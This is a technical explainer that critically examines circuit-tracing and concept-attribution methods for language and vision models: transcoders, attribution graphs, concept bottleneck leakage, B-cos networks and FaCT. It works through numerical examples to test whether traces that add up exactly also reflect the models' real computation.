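An MLP is harder to take apart than an addition because it passes the stream through thousands of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Suppose one neuron computes max(0, *y* + *w* − 1), where *y* and *w* are the activations of "yellow" and "wheel", both between 0 and 1. Increasing "yellow" changes nothing when "wheel" is absent, but raises the output by the same amount when "wheel" is fully present. The link from "yellow" to the output therefore has no fixed strength. Concepts also spread over many neurons, so an analyst would have to track many of these interactions at once.

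Sparse autoencoders don't remove the difficulty, because linking the concepts they find in two layers still requires gradients through the MLP between them.

A transcoder takes the MLP's input *x* and predicts the MLP's output. Each of its features has an input direction *e*, which determines when the feature is active, and an output direction *d*, which determines what it adds to the stream:

*a*ᵢ = φ(*e*ᵢ · *x*)

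predicted output = Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

The function φ sets most of the activations *a*ᵢ to zero, and some versions add constants to both lines. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual outputs, sometimes with a penalty for using many features. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

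### From two directions to an edge

Consider a source feature *s* and a target feature *t* in a later layer, both at the same token. The source adds *a*ₛ*d*ₛ to the stream. The target reads the stream by taking its dot product with *e*ₜ. Since the stream is the sum of everything earlier steps have written, the dot product splits into separate terms:

*h*ₜ = *e*ₜ · *x* = Σ *a*ₛ(*d*ₛ · *e*ₜ) + terms from the input, attention and errors

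Here *h*ₜ is the target's total before φ is applied. The source's term is the edge:

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ(*d*ₛ · *e*ₜ)

This is the source's activation times the overlap between its output direction and the target's input direction. The overlap is fixed after training, so only the activation changes from input to input.

The formula must account for normalisation and attention. Before the MLP reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it by a factor that depends on all its values. Attention can also carry the source's output to other tokens, multiplying it by an attention weight and a fixed matrix. If *J* is the matrix that sums all these routes and scalings, the edge becomes *a*ₛ(*J**d*ₛ · *e*ₜ). For a cross-layer transcoder, the edge is the sum of this quantity over all the layers the source writes to before the target reads.

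In a small example of the calculation, without attention or normalisation, the stream has two dimensions and the target "school bus" has the input direction (0.5, 1).

- "Yellow" has an activation of 2 and the output direction (2, 0). The overlap is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 1, so the edge is 2 × 1 = 2.
- "Wheel" has an activation of 3 and the output direction (−1, 1). The overlap is −1 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 0.5, so the edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

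The target's total is 3.5. In Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, a feature's activation equals its total if the total exceeds a learned threshold, and is 0 otherwise. The table shows the activation of "school bus" for two possible thresholds.

| Concepts present | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" and "wheel" | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| "Yellow" only | 2 | 0 |
| "Wheel" only | 1.5 | 0 |
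| Interaction | 0 | 3.5 |

The edges are 2 and 1.5 in both cases. With the lower threshold, each concept contributes separately, and deleting "wheel" causes a drop of 1.5. With the higher threshold, neither concept is enough to reach it alone, so deleting "wheel" causes a drop of the full 3.5. The interaction depends on the threshold, which the edges don't show.

### What freezing leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues fix the graph's edges by holding the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for the input. By default the graph includes only the active features, so the set of active features is also fixed. The remaining computation is a sum, so the graph is additive even when the network's computation isn't.

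The mildest interactions that the frozen graph misses come from normalisation. In the example, the two concepts together produce the stream (1, 3), whose length is about 3.16. If the network divided the stream by its length, "wheel" would contribute 1.5 / 3.16, or 0.47. Deleting "yellow" would leave (−3, 3), whose length is 4.24, so the contribution of "wheel" would fall to 0.35, but the frozen graph would keep it at 0.47.

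Freezing attention can leave even an essential concept without an edge in a prediction's trace. Suppose an attention head copies "yellow" to the token that computes "school bus", but only if that token also contains "wheel". The frozen graph has an edge from "yellow" to "school bus" but none from "wheel", because "wheel" affects "school bus" only through the attention weight. Yet deleting "wheel" would stop "yellow" from reaching that token.

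Ameisen and colleagues found real cases of this. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but doesn't show why attention picked out that word, presumably because "Aunt" came before it. In another case, Haiku correctly answered "B", for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to features that mark text following "B", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Investigating further by hand, the researchers found three features that respond to correct answers in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

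Inactive features can also help explain an answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but a graph of active features has no node for them. The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about known and invented people.

Some combinations do appear in a graph, in the names of its nodes. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one active feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Such intermediate features are necessary because a feature's total adds separate contributions from each number. If the total passes the feature's threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also pass for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5, because the two totals in each pair add up to the same amount. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore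 can't be computed from the two numbers in one step.

### Could a trace include attention itself?

Attention weights come from scores, and these scores also break down into features. A head scores how strongly token *i* should draw on token *j* by computing *x*ᵢᵀ*Q**x*ⱼ, where *Q* is a fixed matrix. If the streams at both tokens are sums of features, the score becomes

Σ *a*ₛ*a*ᵣ(*d*ₛᵀ*Q**d*ᵣ), summed over features *s* at token *i* and *r* at token *j*

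Each term belongs to a pair of features. In the school bus example, the pair of "wheel" at one token and "yellow" at another would get its own number, which ordinary edges don't provide.

Ameisen and colleagues propose attributing attention in this way, but warn that the number of feature pairs grows quadratically. With about 100 active features per token, as in their transcoders, one head has 10,000 terms for a single pair of tokens. One behaviour may also depend on several heads, so the terms for any single head could be misleading. The scores then pass through a softmax, which makes the weights sum to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the others' weights. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training sparse replacements for attention layers as well.

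### How well do transcoders replace the layers of a vision transformer?

Two studies replaced every MLP in a vision transformer and measured how accuracy changed. Both used CLIP, a network that classifies an image by choosing the label whose text matches it best.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, asked how a network recognizes an abstract concept from a concrete sign for it, such as "angry" from fire and an upset face. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts, trained one transcoder per layer on ImageNet photographs, and traced predictions for 3,000 of the icons. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders for two versions of CLIP, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, separately on three datasets of photographs.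 ViT-B/16 divides images into smaller patches than ViT-B/32. The table shows their results for transcoders that keep the 128 largest positive activations.

| Study | Network and images | Variance unexplained | Original accuracy | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | ViT-B/32, icons | 7.8% | 74.3% | 72.9% |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 | 9.0% | 61.7% | 51.1% |
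| Chatzoudis and colleagues | ViT-B/32, COCO | 8.8% | 43.1% | 39.1% |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | 10.1% | 80.4% | 68.9% |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 6.3% | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | ViT-B/16, COCO | 6.3% | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-100 | 5.5% | 84.3% | 80.9% |

The unexplained variance is an average over layers, and it is a weak indicator of how far accuracy will fall. Errors in one layer alter the input to the next, so they can accumulate. ViT-B/32 lost more than 11 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-100 when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all 12 MLPs, but none when they replaced only the last two.

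Ding and colleagues lost just 1.4 points with a similar amount of unexplained variance. The difference in tasks may explain some of the gap, but the sparsity also differs. Their transcoders keep 1,024 features active per token, although the MLP's output has only 768 numbers. Keeping more features active makes the MLP easier to copy but gives an analyst more to interpret.

Chatzoudis and colleagues emphasize that accuracy barely changed when they replaced the MLPs with transcoders only for the [CLS] token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image. ViT-B/32 then scored 80.9% on ImageNet-100. But the original MLPs still processed every image patch, and [CLS] receives its information from those patches through attention. The result shows that transcoders can replace the MLPs' processing of [CLS], which is much less than the whole network's computation.

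### What the interventions on vision transformers found

Chatzoudis and colleagues trace contributions between layers, not between concepts. They measure the share of each layer's predicted output that comes from the features of each earlier layer. To test these shares, they predicted the final MLP's output without the layer that had the largest share. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four layers with the largest shares left it at 80.6%. The evidence is weaker on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, keeping only those four layers lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 60.0%, about as much as removing the layer with the largest share.

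These edits changed the transcoder's prediction and left CLIP's earlier layers unchanged. A cross-layer transcoder may predict a late MLP's output from an early layer because the information it needs is already available there, even if CLIP does the relevant computation in later layers. The experiment shows which layers the transcoder relies on, so it gives limited support to claims about where CLIP builds its representation.

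Ding and colleagues trace individual features, in graphs that average 162 nodes per image. They start from the predicted label and pass credit backwards along the positive edges, in proportion to each edge's size. They average activations over patches and ignore negative edges, so the graph doesn't show where a concept appeared or what counted against the label.

They then added random noise to the outputs of the features on the strongest paths. At the highest noise level, this typically cut the probability of the correct label by a factor of about 4 when the features carried 10% of the credit, and about 30 when they carried 90%. Adding noise to the same number of random features outside the graph changed the probability by less than 1%. The features in the graph clearly matter, but random features are a weak baseline because about 95% of features are inactive for any given image, so most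 of the random ones probably played no part in the prediction.

In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues kept the features in the graph and disrupted the rest. The graph alone recovered little more of the logit than the same number of randomly chosen features. Restoring the most active 3% of the features outside the graph brought the logit to 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it to 98%. They consider this a small addition. But if the percentages refer to all the features outside the graph, 4% is about 23,600 features, and only about 29,500 are active for a typical image. The prediction would then depend on most of the active features, and the graph would show a tiny fraction of them. The graph does seem to contain features that the prediction depends on, because the logit did not recover when the researchers disrupted the graph's features and restored everything else.

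Ding and colleagues repeated the tracing on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without text. In this model, transcoders left only 2% of the variance unexplained. Features for simple visual patterns again dominated the early layers, but routes through features for written text were much weaker than in CLIP.

### Linking the residual stream directly

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. It describes the residual stream at each layer with features and links neighbouring layers by gradients, so it doesn't need to reproduce attention or the MLP. The edge from feature *u* to feature *d* is

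*I*(*u* → *d*) = (∂*m*/∂*d*)(∂*d*/∂*u*)(*u* − *u*′)

where *m* is the class logit minus the average logit, and *u*′ is the median activation of *u* across the dataset. The edge estimates how much *u* changes the logit by way of *d*. Attention can influence this gradient, but the graph has no separate node for it and doesn't explain what it did. The method also averages over tokens, because tracing hundreds of patches separately would produce an unreadable graph.

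The work tests a standard vision transformer (ViT), DINOv2 and CLIP on 1,500 ImageNet images, with autoencoders that explain more than 85% of the variance at each layer. It measures how much of the logit a graph preserves, rather than accuracy after replacement. The table gives averages over graphs of different sizes. "Causality" is the average proportional fall in later nodes when the researchers remove the graph's nodes from an earlier layer.

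| | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit preserved by the graph | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Logit preserved by random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Causality, graph | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Causality, random features | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

The graphs preserve far more of the logit than random features do. The causality test comes closer to testing the edges, but it removes all of a layer's nodes together, so two edges could swap targets without affecting the score. The choice of gradient also matters a great deal, because gradients in vision transformers are noisy. Correcting them raised the preserved logit for ViT from 74.2% to 94.1%.

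For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the graph shows "green" in the early layers, "round" from the seventh layer, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths from the tenth. The paper concludes that this last feature combines colour and shape. The edges are consistent with this conclusion, but they can't show whether the feature needs both.

In another graph, "graffiti", "container" and "wheel" led to "freight car". Graffiti often appears on freight cars in ImageNet but doesn't make something a freight car. For seven classes with a known false cue like this, the researchers found the cue in the graph of a single image and removed its feature from the network. The network's score for telling real examples of the class from images that contain only the cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect). A method that analyses each class's entire training set reached 0.917. Removing the features lowered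 overall accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%. This is good evidence that the graphs can identify features the classifier uses, and that the effect of removing them extends beyond the image that produced the graph.

### Error nodes and exact agreement

A transcoder never reproduces an MLP perfectly. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalized error of 21.7%, and their largest for a small 18-layer language model had an error of 11.5%. When transcoders replaced the small model's MLPs, it chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases, where the original was at least 80% confident.

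To explain a particular prompt, the researchers add back, as a constant, the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder misses. The graph shows this as an error node, with outgoing edges but no incoming ones. With the errors restored and the attention and normalisation frozen, the outputs match the original model's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder works as the MLP does. The sum claim holds if the error nodes are included, but their part of the sum is unexplained. In a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

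Even a transcoder with no error could use a different mechanism from the original model, as toy networks with a known computation confirm. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example from a prompt about capital cities. Per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, along with "Denmark" features that reinforced them. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but if the original model takes those steps, the graph omits them.

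The researchers therefore tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. Across pairs of features, the influence calculated from a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the later feature changed when the earlier one was removed. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. One layer after an edit, the predicted and actual changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. The tests also kept attention at its original values, so they couldn't detect effects that occur through changes in attention.

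Editing features with the transcoders in place can show that a graph describes the replacement model, but not that it describes the original. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made their edits this way in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, which studies Gemma-3-4B, a model that answers questions about images. Their transcoders cover only the part of Gemma that processes language, which receives the image from a separate vision encoder. The graph therefore begins after the network has formed much of its representation of the image.

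### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If *A* is the matrix of these values, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

Sparse replacement models keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. Because the influence calculation ignores signs, a concept whose positive and negative effects cancel can still rank highly.

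Pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features that the graph shows. For one prompt, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. After pruning, the visible contributions no longer add up to the output, and a concept missing from the graph may still have had a modest effect.

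The features that remain in a graph also depend on the output it is meant to explain. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built two graphs for each prompt in the language model Gemma-2-2B, one to explain the next token and one to explain the score of a linear classifier that detects toxic text from the model's activations. Removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without ever changing the next token. Removing those that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but left the score at 101.8. A trace of the output can therefore omit a concept that the network represents strongly, although the separation was weaker for truthfulness.

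Researchers then group the remaining features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues merged three features for the word "digital" because all of them helped the smaller, 18-layer model produce the "D" in an acronym. They tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Some grouping is hard to avoid because what people regard as one concept may have many features. For example, across 12 prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active every time.

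The researchers usually edited whole groups of features, and for each group they chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. A successful edit therefore supports a link between two groups, but individual edges within that link could still be wrong. The concept names can also be wrong. From examples of ordinary text, the researchers at first took the 6-and-9 feature to mean "the sum ends in 5". They discovered the mistake only because they could check the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100, and no such complete check exists for "fire" or "round fruit".

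Ding and colleagues automated the naming of features. A language model listed what was visible in the icons for each abstract concept, and each feature received the words whose presence best matched its activation. For each icon, the method discards words for things the icon doesn't contain. Three people then judged links between the named features and the target, such as "fire" and "angry". Among the links on which a majority agreed, 74.6% had a specific relation to the target, compared with 22.9% for mismatched targets. But the names for "angry" can only come from things seen in "angry" icons, so even random features would tend to receive fitting names. Labelling random features from the same icons would show how much of the difference comes from the graph.

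## Can a classifier be built so that its trace adds up exactly?

Ameisen and colleagues needed error nodes because their transcoders didn't reproduce everything the original layers computed. Researchers who are free to change the classifier can avoid this gap by building the concepts into it, so that the later layers receive only the concept activations. The contributions can then add up exactly to the logit. But the activations may carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, and an exact sum doesn't necessarily predict the effect of removing a concept.

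### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models, which date from 2020, first predict a list of named concepts and then classify the image from that list. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes them as an encoder *g*, which maps an image *x* to concept activations *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and a classifier head *f*, which maps those activations to a label *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). When the head is linear, each logit is a weighted sum of the concept activations plus a constant, so anyone can check the last step by hand. The encoder is still an ordinary deep network, and nothing in the model shows how it detected a concept such as a wheel.

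The activations can also carry extra information. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.91 for the wheels of school buses and 0.99 for the wheels of lorries. Both values mean a wheel is present, but the head can use the difference to tell the two classes apart, and the explanation will attribute the result to "wheel". Researchers call this leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites two groups that discussed it in 2021 and says it makes a model harder to interpret and to correct by editing its concepts.

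Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't lower accuracy. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model raised its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Earlier work had tested for leakage by keeping only concepts known to be irrelevant to the task and measuring how much accuracy remained. The 2025 paper extends this to all *k* concepts. It ranks them by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first, and compares the learned values with the true ones as predictors of the label:

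LEAK = (1/(*kZ*)) Σ max(gapₗ, 0), summed over *l* = 1 to *k*

Here gapₗ is the advantage of the learned values at step *l*, and *Z* scales the result. A score of 0 means the learned values never predict the label better than the true values, and a score near 1 means heavy leakage.

Other measures use mutual information, *I*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as occurring when the predicted concept *Ĉ*ᵢ reveals more about the label *Y* than the true concept *C*ᵢ does (*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)). These quantities are hard to estimate. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested an information-based measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

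*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four designs, using one training run of each. Concept-task leakage is the extra information a predicted concept carries about the label, and interconcept leakage is the extra information two predicted concepts carry about each other.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
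| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number, which leaves more room for extra information. The energy-based model scores almost 0 on leakage because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so low leakage doesn't show that a model uses its concepts.

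The simplest remedy is a hard bottleneck, which rounds each concept to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. Both kinds of wheel in the example above would become 1. Rounding also discards the encoder's confidence, and some leakage can remain. If a picture looks like a bus, for example, the encoder could still output 1 for "wheel" when the picture has no wheel. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a more principled goal, a representation that holds all the information about its concept and nothing else.

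Closing the leaks can make a classifier less accurate when the chosen concepts don't cover everything the task requires. Some models therefore let the head also use a second, unconstrained representation of the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that removing such a bypass can substantially reduce accuracy. A trace that lists only the named concepts would leave out whatever came through the bypass.

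### Turning a network into a weighted sum

Leakage fixes don't make the encoder any less opaque. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, approached that problem by changing the layers themselves. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs *x* by weights *w* and adds the results. A B-cos neuron computes

B-cos(*x*; *w*) = *ŵ*ᵀ*x* · |cos(*x*, *ŵ*)|^(B−1)

where *ŵ* is the weight vector scaled to length 1, cos(*x*, *ŵ*) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and B is a number above 1 that the researcher chooses.

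Suppose B = 2 and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. A neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. For a neuron with weights (1, 0), the ordinary product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. No neuron can output more than the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when its weights line up with the input. Training for high logits therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

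For a given input, the cosine is just a number, and it can be absorbed into the weights. Each layer then has the form *W̃*(*x*)*x*, and a stack of layers collapses into one matrix:

logits = *W̃*_L … *W̃*₂*W̃*₁ *x* = *W*(*x*) *x*

A pixel's contribution to a class's logit is the pixel's value times its entry in that class's row of *W*(*x*). These contributions sum to the logit, even though *W*(*x*) differs from image to image.

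*B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that ordinary ReLU networks can be rewritten in a similar way. It argues that the B-cos version is more meaningful because its weights align with the input, which the weights of a ReLU network generally don't do.

Ordinary networks also add constants, called biases, which can't be attributed to any pixel. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that biases can decide a prediction, and that in small networks with certain normalisation layers they made up most of the difference between the top two classes. They removed the biases from their convolutional networks and treated the scaling in normalisation layers as another set of input-dependent weights. Attention can also be written as input-dependent weights. But vision transformers also add a code for each patch's position, so their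 pixel contributions don't sum to the whole logit.

Böhle and colleagues tested where the contributions fall by arranging nine images of different classes in a grid. In a B-cos ResNet-50, 90.2% of the positive contribution to a class fell on the correct image, compared with 57.5% for integrated gradients on the same network. The B-cos version was 0.2 percentage points less accurate than a conventional ResNet-50 after standard training, and 1.4 points less accurate after a longer training recipe. The drop in accuracy was 0.8 points for DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, but 10.3 points for the smallest vision transformer.

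Without biases, some networks learned to use the edges of the image in their place. The edges raised the logits of every class, and the object then lowered the logits of the wrong classes. The contributions correctly highlighted the edges, which made them accurate but hard to interpret. Böhle and colleagues reduced this effect by changing the training targets.

Researchers have since extended the approach beyond image networks trained from scratch. *B-cosification* (2024) converts existing image networks, and *B-cos LM* (2025) converts language models.

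### How FaCT adds the concepts

B-cos networks show which pixels contributed, but not which concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, who presented FaCT at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, start with a B-cos network already trained on ImageNet and keep its weights fixed. They insert a sparse autoencoder at a chosen layer and train it to reconstruct that layer's activations, *F*:

*U* = ReLU(*W*_enc *F*)

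*F̆* = *VU*

*U* contains the concept activations at every image position, and *V* contains the dictionary. The final models usually allow 16 or 32 active concepts at each position. The rest of the network receives the reconstruction *F̆* instead of *F*, so it can use only the information in the concepts.

Since the later layers are B-cos layers, their effect on *F̆* is a single matrix. For class *c*, the derivation is

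logit_c = *W̃*_c(*F̆*) *F̆* = *W̃*_c(*F̆*) *VU* = Σ contribution of concept *k*, summed over all *k*

where a concept's contribution is its activation times its combined weight, added up over the image positions. The autoencoder has no biases, so nothing is left over.

By the same reasoning, each concept activation is a sum of pixel contributions. A ReLU multiplies each number by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise, so it is also an input-dependent weight, and the step from *F* to *U* joins the chain of B-cos layers below it. FaCT can therefore highlight the pixels that produced "wheel", whereas CRAFT enlarges a coarse heatmap. For the vision transformer version, the position codes should again leave the pixel sum incomplete, but they don't affect the sum from concepts to logits.

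Parchami-Araghi and colleagues link concepts in two layers by placing an autoencoder at each layer. They then break down a late concept's activation, instead of the logit, into a sum of contributions from early concepts. In the school bus graph, for example, "curve" accounts for 2.9% of the activation of "wheel".

### Accuracy, consistency and interpretability

FaCT was tested on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer. Inserting an autoencoder lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points at every reported layer, compared with the B-cos network. The total loss from making a conventional classifier traceable could be somewhat larger. On a dataset of bird species, accuracy fell by less than 1 point. With DenseNet-121, FaCT took at most 112 seconds to classify 50,000 images, compared with 104 for the B-cos network.

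The researchers devised the C²-score to measure whether a concept responds to the same thing in different images. They describe the highlighted part of each image with features from DINOv2, then average the similarity between images, giving more weight to those that activate the concept strongly. They then subtract the similarity that random highlights would produce. This subtraction matters for methods such as CRAFT, which find separate concepts for each class, because images of one class resemble each other anyway. Random highlights scored about 0.40 within a class but 0.0005 across all of ImageNet.

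In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, while the channels of the B-cos network scored 0.09. Both used the same highlighting method, so the difference should come from the concepts. The score measures how similar the highlighted regions are in DINOv2's features, so a concept could score well and still contribute almost nothing to a prediction.

In a study, 38 volunteers saw ten images per concept and rated how interpretable the concept was on a scale from 1 to 5. The study covered 200 FaCT concepts from DenseNet-121 and 60 B-cos channels, half of each from an early layer and half from a late one. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts far higher than the channels. Their ratings also tended to agree with the C²-score. Its ranking of late concepts correlated positively with every volunteer's ratings, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them.

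The study also tested the highlights by showing each FaCT concept to one group with them and to another without. For early concepts, highlights raised the average rating by about half a point. One concept for upward curves rose from 1.8 to 4.3. But the published comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlights, and each group had only about four people. Concepts selected for low ratings tend to score higher with a second group by chance, so the half point may overstate the benefit.

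These ratings measure interpretability, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The participants never saw how a concept affected a prediction, so they couldn't judge whether its contribution was right.

### Deleting concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT's contributions by deleting concepts. For 400 images from 50 ImageNet classes, they removed concepts from most to least important and recorded how fast the top logit and the accuracy fell. They compared FaCT's ranking of the concepts with rankings by saliency, which uses gradients, and by Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the output's variation comes from each concept when many are masked at random. FaCT's ranking produced the steepest falls in both DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, especially at early layers.

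The comparison with Sobol indices is less impressive than it looks, because their poor result may partly reflect a noisy estimate. CRAFT, which has few concepts per class, estimates the indices from 32 sampling designs. With at least 8,192 concepts, the researchers could use only four, which still took more than 32,000 runs per image. FaCT's contributions do have a practical advantage, because they don't require thousands of runs.

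At early layers, accuracy collapsed after the removal of just a few concepts, which turned out to be active in every image. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, which an autoencoder would normally store in its biases. This autoencoder has no biases, so it has to use concepts instead. When they repeated the test without deleting these concepts, accuracy no longer collapsed suddenly, but FaCT's ranking still did best.

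The always-active concepts resemble the image edges that B-cos networks used as substitute biases. The sum remains exact, but part of it comes from concepts that give little information about a particular picture's content. Readers of a trace would need to see these concepts marked separately.

### A basketball taken for a volleyball

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also used FaCT to examine a basketball photograph that DenseNet-121 had labelled "volleyball". In their slides, the volleyball logit is 3.7 and the basketball logit is 3.0. Four concepts contributed to both classes: a ball, sports jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. Of the two other concepts shown, one contributed only to "volleyball" and the other only to "basketball".

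This comparison is possible because FaCT's classes share concepts. Subtracting each concept's contribution to "basketball" from its contribution to "volleyball" would give differences that sum to exactly 0.7, the gap between the logits. When the researchers applied CRAFT to the same picture, it found what looked like the same floor twice, once for each class, with no link between the two.

The published figure gives each contribution as a percentage of all the positive contributions to its class, so the two classes' percentages are of different totals and can't be subtracted directly. The figure shows what the classes have in common, which makes the confusion understandable, but a concept that helped both equally can't explain why the classifier chose "volleyball". The researchers also didn't test whether removing the volleyball concept would change the label.

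### Is FaCT "faithful by design"?

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe FaCT's explanations as "faithful-by-design". This is true of the claim that the trace adds up exactly, for the network that contains the autoencoder. It doesn't necessarily hold for the original B-cos network, because that network used the full activations *F* and FaCT uses only their reconstruction. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) makes this distinction for language models, calling a model that runs on reconstructed activations an "SAE-based proxy" for the original.

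The original and modified networks can make different predictions even if their accuracy is similar. If the original is right on 75% of images and the modified network on 72%, they could disagree on as few as 3% of images or as many as 53%. This matters a lot to someone who wants to explain the original classifier, but not to someone who uses FaCT as the classifier, because the trace describes the model they are using.

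Each autoencoder also creates a different network. When the researchers trained autoencoders with different sparsity settings on the same layer, the dictionaries had a similarity of 0.76 at an early layer and 0.70 at a late one, where 1 means identical. Two versions of FaCT could therefore give the same photograph different traces, and both traces would add up exactly. The accuracy results appear to come from networks with one autoencoder, but a trace across two concept layers needs two.

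The intervention claim is a separate matter, because the weights in the sum depend on the input. Return to the B-cos neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that it detects school buses. "Wheel" supplies the first input, 3, and "yellow" the second, 4. The cosine is 1, so the contributions are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which add up to the output of 5. Removing a concept changes the angle as well as the input:

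| Concept | Contribution | Output after removal | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wheel" | 1.8 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| "Yellow" | 3.2 | 1.08 | 3.92 |
| Total | 5 | | 6.36 |

Without "yellow", the cosine drops to 0.6, and the effective weight on "wheel" drops from 0.6 to 0.36. So "yellow" also increases the weight on "wheel", but the trace counts that effect as part of the contribution from "wheel".

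The difference can be much larger. The classifier 4*wy* needs both "wheel" and "yellow", and its formula can be written as a weighted sum in more than one way:

4*wy* = (2*y*)*w* + (2*w*)*y*

4*wy* = (4*y*)*w* + 0*y*

With both concepts present, the first version gives contributions of 2 and 2, and the second gives 4 and 0. Both are exact for every input, yet removing either concept lowers the logit by 4. The second version therefore gives "yellow" a contribution of 0 even though the prediction depends on it completely. B-cos layers split the logit by treating the cosine as part of the weight. This is one reasonable way to split it, but an exact sum doesn't show that it is the right one.

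*SIC* (2025), which defends the faithfulness of B-cos explanations, explicitly assumes fixed weights when explaining an input, while acknowledging that the weights vary between inputs. This assumption is fine for describing how the network weighted a given image, but deleting a concept creates a new input with new weights.

The deletion experiments show that FaCT's contributions are a good guide to which concepts matter most, but contributions that rank concepts well can still be wrong about the size of each effect. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report how fast the logit falls, but not whether each fall equals the contribution. They write that the scores reveal a concept's "exact impact on a downstream classification", which is correct only if "impact" means its share of the sum.

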